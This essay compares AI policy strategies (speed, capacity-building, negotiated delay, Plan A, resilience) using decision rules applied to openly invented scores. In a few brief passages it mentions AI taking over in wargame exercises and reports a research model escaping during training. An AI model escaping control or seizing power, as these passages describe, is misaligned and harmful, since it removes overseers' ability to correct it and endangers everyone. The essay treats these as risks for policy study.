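Suppose a government has to choose between speed, capacity-building and negotiated delay. Speed means letting developers move as fast as they can. Capacity-building, the strategy Winter and Bullock recommend, means letting development continue while the government hires experts, tests models and passes laws that halt development if specified dangers appear. Negotiated delay means agreeing with rivals to hold back the most advanced systems for about ten years.

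The government doesn't know what kind of AI it is dealing with. Developers may be able to control it with methods they already have, or it may be dangerous in ways they could fix if they had time. AI may also be an ordinary technology, which can change society greatly but only as fast as people and organisations adapt to it. The scores below are invented and run from 0 for an existential catastrophe to 100 for the best realistic outcome.

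| Policy | Controllable AI | Dangerous AI that time can fix | Ordinary technology | Average | Worst score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 100 | 0 | 60 | 53.3 | 0 | 75 |
| Capacity-building with triggers | 90 | 45 | 58 | 64.3 | 45 | 30 |
| Negotiated delay | 65 | 75 | 50 | 63.3 | 50 | 35 |

Regret is the gap between a policy's score and the best score in the same column. If AI is dangerous, for example, speed scores 0 and delay scores 75, so the regret for speed is 75.

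A government that considers all three kinds of AI equally likely and wants the best average score chooses capacity-building, which leads by one point. A government that uses maximin chooses delay, because its worst score is the least bad. Capacity-building is best again under minimax regret, which keeps the largest regret as small as possible. Speed loses under all three rules, but it can have the best average if the three kinds of AI are not equally likely.

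| Chance that AI is controllable, dangerous, ordinary | Speed | Capacity-building | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-third each | 53 | 64 | 63 |
| 80%, 5%, 15% | 89 | 83 | 63 |
| 30%, 50%, 20% | 42 | 61 | 67 |

If the chance that AI is an ordinary technology stays at 20%, speed has the best average score when the chance of dangerous AI is below about 15%, capacity-building when it is between about 15% and 39%, and delay when it is higher. The median AI researcher's 5% and Christiano's 50% for the fastest development would therefore lead to opposite policies, even if everyone agreed on the scores.

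Values affect the scores themselves. A minister who counts only existing people might take ten points off every score for delay, because some of those people would die waiting. Delay's worst score would then be 40, and capacity-building would be the better choice even under maximin.

### Where these rules go wrong

An average is only as reliable as the probabilities used to calculate it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody has a sound basis for these probabilities, because there is no record of similar cases and no precise model to derive them from. Giving every possibility an equal chance doesn't avoid the problem. If the government split dangerous AI into two kinds, accidental and deliberate, the total probability of dangerous AI would rise from a third to a half, although nothing about AI had changed.

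Maximin can be used without probabilities, but it ignores them even when they are reliable. A government that used it would choose delay even if the chance of dangerous AI were one in a million. Its choice can also depend on tiny differences in scores. If capacity-building scored 51 instead of 45 when AI is dangerous, the government would choose it over delay.

A stranger flaw of minimax regret is that a rejected option can change the result. Suppose someone proposes a complete shutdown that scores 10, 90 and 20. Its largest regret is 90, so the government turns it down. But the proposal raises the best possible score for dangerous AI from 75 to 90, which raises capacity-building's largest regret to 45, while delay's stays at 35. The government would then switch from capacity-building to delay because of a proposal it had rejected.

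### A guaranteed share as a condition

A government could treat shared benefit as one more part of the score. Under the optimistic probabilities in the second row, speed scores 89 and capacity-building 83. Suppose only capacity-building guarantees a share of the benefits to people outside the leading country. If that guarantee is worth five points, speed still scores higher, 89 to 88, and those people are left without a guarantee.

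The alternative is to make the guarantee a condition and reject any policy that lacks it before comparing scores. Supporters of speed then have a reason to add the guarantee to their policy. If adding it lowers their score by two points, speed scores 87 and still wins. The government pursues the same policy, except that the outsiders now get a share.

A condition also makes it easier to stay flexible while keeping promises. A country could put the minimum share in its constitution or in a treaty and leave its other AI rules open to revision. But a condition makes sense only if meeting it requires little sacrifice. If it meant giving up 30 points, or made a catastrophe more likely, most people would want to relax it, which is a reason to keep the guaranteed percentage low.

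### Testing a policy against thousands of futures

Researchers at RAND developed robust decision making for cases of deep uncertainty. Analysts start with a proposed policy and simulate it in thousands of possible futures, varying factors such as how fast AI improves and whether China cooperates. They then look for what the failures have in common, revise the policy accordingly, and test it again. They may also add signposts, which are events officials watch for that trigger a prepared change of plan.

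The scores for dangerous AI allow a small version of this test. Suppose capacity-building scores 75, the same as delay, if its triggers work in time, and 0 if they don't. Its score of 45 then implies a 60% chance that they work in time. A government that needed four years to prepare and started at once had the same chance of being ready in time. If it starts two years later, that chance falls to 40% and capacity-building's score falls to 30. Capacity-building's average then drops to 59, well below delay's 63.

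With equal probabilities, capacity-building beats delay only if the triggers work at least 56% of the time. A government that prefers capacity-building should therefore put great effort into the shutdown equipment, legal powers and drills that make the triggers work.

Robust decision making still requires judgement, because somebody has to define failure. If a policy must score at least 40 in every column, both capacity-building and delay pass. At 48 only delay passes, and at 55 no policy does. A policy that fails in 500 of 10,000 simulations doesn't necessarily have a 5% chance of failing, since the analysts may have included many unlikely futures. Running more simulations also won't help if the model behind them is wrong about how AI works.

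### Ceilings on risk

With a risk ceiling, the government rules out any policy whose chance of causing an existential catastrophe is above a limit, such as 5%, and chooses the best of the rest. In the example, speed always ends in catastrophe if AI is dangerous, so it passes only if the chance of dangerous AI is 5% or less. Capacity-building, whose triggers fail 40% of the time, passes if that chance is 12.5% or less.

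Nuclear regulators set similar limits for reactor accidents. Their engineers can test pumps and valves thousands of times, but estimates of AI risk differ so much that almost any policy can pass or fail the limit, depending on whose estimate the government uses.

Every available policy may also exceed the ceiling. In a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo recommends a ten-year delay that he thinks would still leave about a 15% chance of total catastrophe. He considers every alternative worse. If he is right, a 5% ceiling rules out every option, including doing nothing, and the government can only choose the least risky one it can find.

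### A parliament of moral views

A decision-maker may also be unsure which moral view is right. Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed handling this with an imaginary parliament. Each moral view gets delegates in proportion to how likely the decision-maker thinks it is to be correct. The delegates then bargain and vote.

Suppose a minister gives 45 seats in a parliament to the view that only existing people count, 35 to the view that future people count too, and 20 to a view concerned mainly with fairness. Delegates for existing people want speed, and delegates for future people want delay. The fairness delegates can give either side a majority, so both sides offer them a small guaranteed share of the benefits, which interferes little with either side's aims. The guarantee passes even though only a fifth of the delegates consider it most important.

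The two larger groups can also make a deal. Delegates for existing people care strongly about new medicines, while delegates for future people worry about the few systems that could cause extinction. They could agree to approve medical AI quickly and delay the most dangerous systems.

But the outcome depends on how the delegates bargain. If the fairness delegates join the larger side, speed wins with 65 votes and the delegates for future people get nothing. Bostrom proposes that the delegates bargain as if each option's chance of winning equalled its share of the votes, which gives a minority something to trade. The minister also has to allot the seats, and another minister would allot them differently. Bargaining also can't correct mistakes about facts. If all the delegates wrongly believe that AI is easy to control, they may agree on a policy that ends in disaster.

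### Plan A

Real proposals seldom name a decision rule, but they combine beliefs about AI with judgements about which losses matter most. The most detailed recent case for delay is Plan A, which Kokotajlo and five colleagues published in July 2026 in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. In their scenario, an agreement between the United States and China postpones superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They recommend this course but put the chance that something like it will happen at only 5–20%.

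Both countries would ban the explosive progress that could follow if AI took over AI research. Developers would publish how they train their models and what they do in their research data centres, but customers' conversations would stay private. Each government would regulate its own companies and could see what the other was doing. With research public and explosive progress banned, companies in several countries could catch up with the leaders, so no single one would dominate.

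By the time such a deal collapsed, both sides might have ten or even 100 times as much computing power as before, and a new race would be even faster. Plan A therefore lets each country destroy the other's new chips. Each could use a remote switch, or the United States could build its data centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, where destroying them would be less likely to start a war. This is meant to keep options open, since both sides could return roughly to where they started.

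Even this delay would be a time of very rapid change. In the scenario, development stops for about six months in 2029 while inspectors set up their equipment, and stops again in the 2030s once AI matches the best human experts. Vast numbers of these systems then work on making superintelligence safe. The economy doubles about once a year, and by 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have paid jobs. Everyone receives a dividend, but foreigners get less than Americans. Kokotajlo says this gap is a prediction, and he would like the payments to be equal in the long run.

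Plan A partly avoids the conflict between safety and saving lives because expert-level AI would also do medical research. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, expects a cure for cancer by 2035.

Even without such cures, the minister who counts only existing people might accept the plan. Of today's 8 billion people, 620 million are expected to die within ten years. With a remaining 15% risk of catastrophe, 6.3 billion would, on average, live to benefit from superintelligence. Launching ten years earlier would do better only if its risk were below about 22%. Kokotajlo thinks people are more likely than not to lose control of AI in the present race. On his estimate, the plan is better even for people now alive, so his disagreement with supporters of speed is largely about facts.

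### Why not wait longer?

Alexander gives several reasons against a much longer delay. Agreements between rivals tend to break down. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026, three years after Russia suspended it. Each side might also hide some chips. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of them, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than ten years to become dangerous. Better chips and algorithms would eventually let small laboratories build dangerous AI. Meanwhile the world would remain exposed to nuclear war and pandemics, which advanced AI might help prevent.

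The AI Futures Project has tested its ideas in about 100 exercises in which players act as governments, companies and AI systems. About ten started with an informal agreement on something like Plan A, and these ended much better on average than the rest. But in one of them, governments restricted computing power without making research public. Safety research hardly advanced, a new US administration removed the limits, and AI took over. In another, developers made AI safe, but the US president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi Jinping.

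These exercises are useful for finding weak points, such as a change of government, but they are poor evidence that Plan A would work. The players were guessing what real leaders would do, and the ten games began after the hardest step, when both countries already wanted a deal.

### What do the critics dispute?

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, collects many of the objections, including that China might accept equality with the United States but not a deal that keeps it behind, while the United States would insist on keeping its lead. Mowshowitz replies that many treaties looked impossible until governments signed them. This is a reason to prepare for a deal, but not to rely on one.

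The deal also has to last. In a comment on Mowshowitz's post, a member of the Plan A team puts the chance that the deal would dissolve or seriously weaken before 2040 at about 50%. If delay's score of 75 for dangerous AI assumes that the deal lasts, and a collapse would score 20, a 50% chance of collapse lowers that score to 47.5 and delay's average to 54. Capacity-building would also score lower if its emergency halt relied on the same deal, but its average would still be 59.

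Other critics accept the need for delay but would slow down something else. The researcher Tom Davidson would stop the growth in computing power and let algorithms improve, so that a broken deal would not leave both sides with huge stocks of chips. Kokotajlo calls this a reasonable alternative. His main objection is that algorithms, unlike chips, can't be destroyed once they exist.

Plan A's openness raises the same problem. In an online discussion with the AI Futures Project, one critic fears that researchers will publish an algorithm so efficient that superintelligence can run on modest hardware. The critic would let only vetted researchers see advanced work. Lukas Finnveden replies that both the US and Chinese governments would then have the algorithm and could run it in secret. Publication makes cheating easier to notice but is irreversible, so even people who agree about the danger can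 disagree about which option to preserve.

Critics also worry that governments could abuse their control over chips and algorithms. Kokotajlo answers that without explosive progress, a six-month lead would not let anyone take over the world, and that openness would expose a developer who trained AI to serve one person. This is a strong reply to fears of a secret plot by a company, but a weaker one to fears of a president who openly defies the rules, as the exercise that ended in dictatorship illustrates.

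Some people want to shut down advanced AI development altogether. The AI Futures Project concedes that this "might even be better than Plan A". It prefers Plan A mainly because it expects a shutdown to collapse eventually, and because a shutdown would give up the benefits of expert-level AI.

The most basic objection to Plan A is that superintelligence isn't coming soon. Mowshowitz thinks it probably is, but agrees that anyone who doubts this should oppose the plan.

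### Resilience

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) start from different assumptions. They call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think people and organisations will determine how quickly its effects are felt. For example, AI may discover drugs much faster, but clinical trials will still take years. They would therefore look for ways to speed up trials as well as better ways to discover drugs.

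Resilience is the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that a new AI ability affects society only through a long chain of events, which gives people many chances to intervene. A company that sells synthetic DNA can check orders for dangerous sequences, whether or not the customer used AI. Hospitals and power companies can use AI to find and repair weaknesses in their computers before criminals exploit them.

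Kapoor and Narayanan explain why they prefer such defences to limits on who may have advanced AI in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. Publicly available models are at most a few months behind the leading ones, so restrictions can delay access to advanced AI only briefly. To delay it longer, a government would have to control which models and research people may publish. The United States once restricted the export of encryption software because it might help criminals. It later lifted those limits, and encryption made online banking possible.

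Narayanan and Kapoor don't reject every restriction, but they want stronger reasons for one that acts before any harm has occurred, burdens people who didn't cause the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. Their position depends on a judgement about legitimate government as well as about risk. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

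They also look for policies that help, or at least do no harm, if their own view of AI is wrong. Early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers meet that test. Open release of models may not, so they recommend it cautiously for now and want governments to be ready to change course.

Suppose a resilience policy scores 85 if AI is controllable, 20 if it is dangerous and 75 if it is an ordinary technology. With a 10% chance of dangerous AI, resilience would have the highest average score of the four policies if the chance of an ordinary technology were above about 38%. With a 30% chance of dangerous AI, that threshold rises to 50%. The case for making resilience the main policy therefore depends on being fairly confident that organisations will continue to determine the pace of change.

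A country may also have a selfish reason to invest in resilience. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that the value of AI depends on how much benefit is left after losses from accidents and misuse. A country that gains 100 from AI and loses 40 to accidents is worse off than one that gains 80 and loses 10.

Resilience works best against survivable, repeated harms such as cyberattacks, but it is no help after an extinction. Focusing on deployment also misses some dangers, since OpenAI's research model escaped in September while still in training. Better-defended computers would limit the damage from such an escape, but they might not stop a superintelligence.

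Resilience is also hard to organise. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that it requires Congress, many agencies and thousands of local bodies to work together, whereas a president can issue an order to a few AI companies. This makes restrictions tempting even when resilience would work better.

### What would make each side switch?

The table shows where each position might move and which of its beliefs or values would have to change. In most cases, one of the two changes could be enough.

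| Position | Might switch to | Belief about the facts that would have to change | Value judgement that would have to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | A long delay | The risk is low, or waiting would hardly reduce it | Only people now alive count |
| Capacity-building | Strict rules now | Governments will have time to act when danger signs appear | Harmful early rules are worse than some extra risk |
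| Plan A | A shutdown | No agreement could hold for several decades | People now alive should not have to give up the benefits of advanced AI |
| Resilience | Limits on developing advanced AI | Organisations set the pace of AI's effects | Governments should not restrict freedom because of disputed dangers |

Bostrom's timing model already includes the first switch, because its optimal wait is longer when the risk starts high and falls at a moderate rate. Winter and Bullock accept that strict rules may become necessary. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that evidence for stable agreements lasting decades would be a strong argument for something like a shutdown. He would want to go faster if a ten-year slowdown meant simply trusting the Chinese government not to take over the world. These groups say much less about which values they would give up, so the last column is an inference from their arguments.

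New evidence could settle some of the factual disputes. Kapoor and colleagues plan regular tests of whether AI can do open-ended research. In the first results, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers by leading AI agents. If the agents begin to pass, supporters of resilience will have more reason to consider limits on development. If they still fail at the end of 2028, Kokotajlo will have less reason to expect an explosion soon. Both sides could say now which results would change their minds, so that neither could explain away an unwelcome result later.

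Governments don't have to wait for those results to act. Kokotajlo, Winter and Bullock, and Narayanan and Kapoor all want more AI experts in government, more openness from developers and better protection for whistleblowers. These measures are useful whether AI turns out to be dangerous or ordinary.

Open models are a harder case because developers cannot undo a release, whereas a government can lift a ban at any time. The aim of keeping options open therefore favours banning the release of the few models that tests show to be dangerous, with an expiry date on each ban, and letting developers release the rest.
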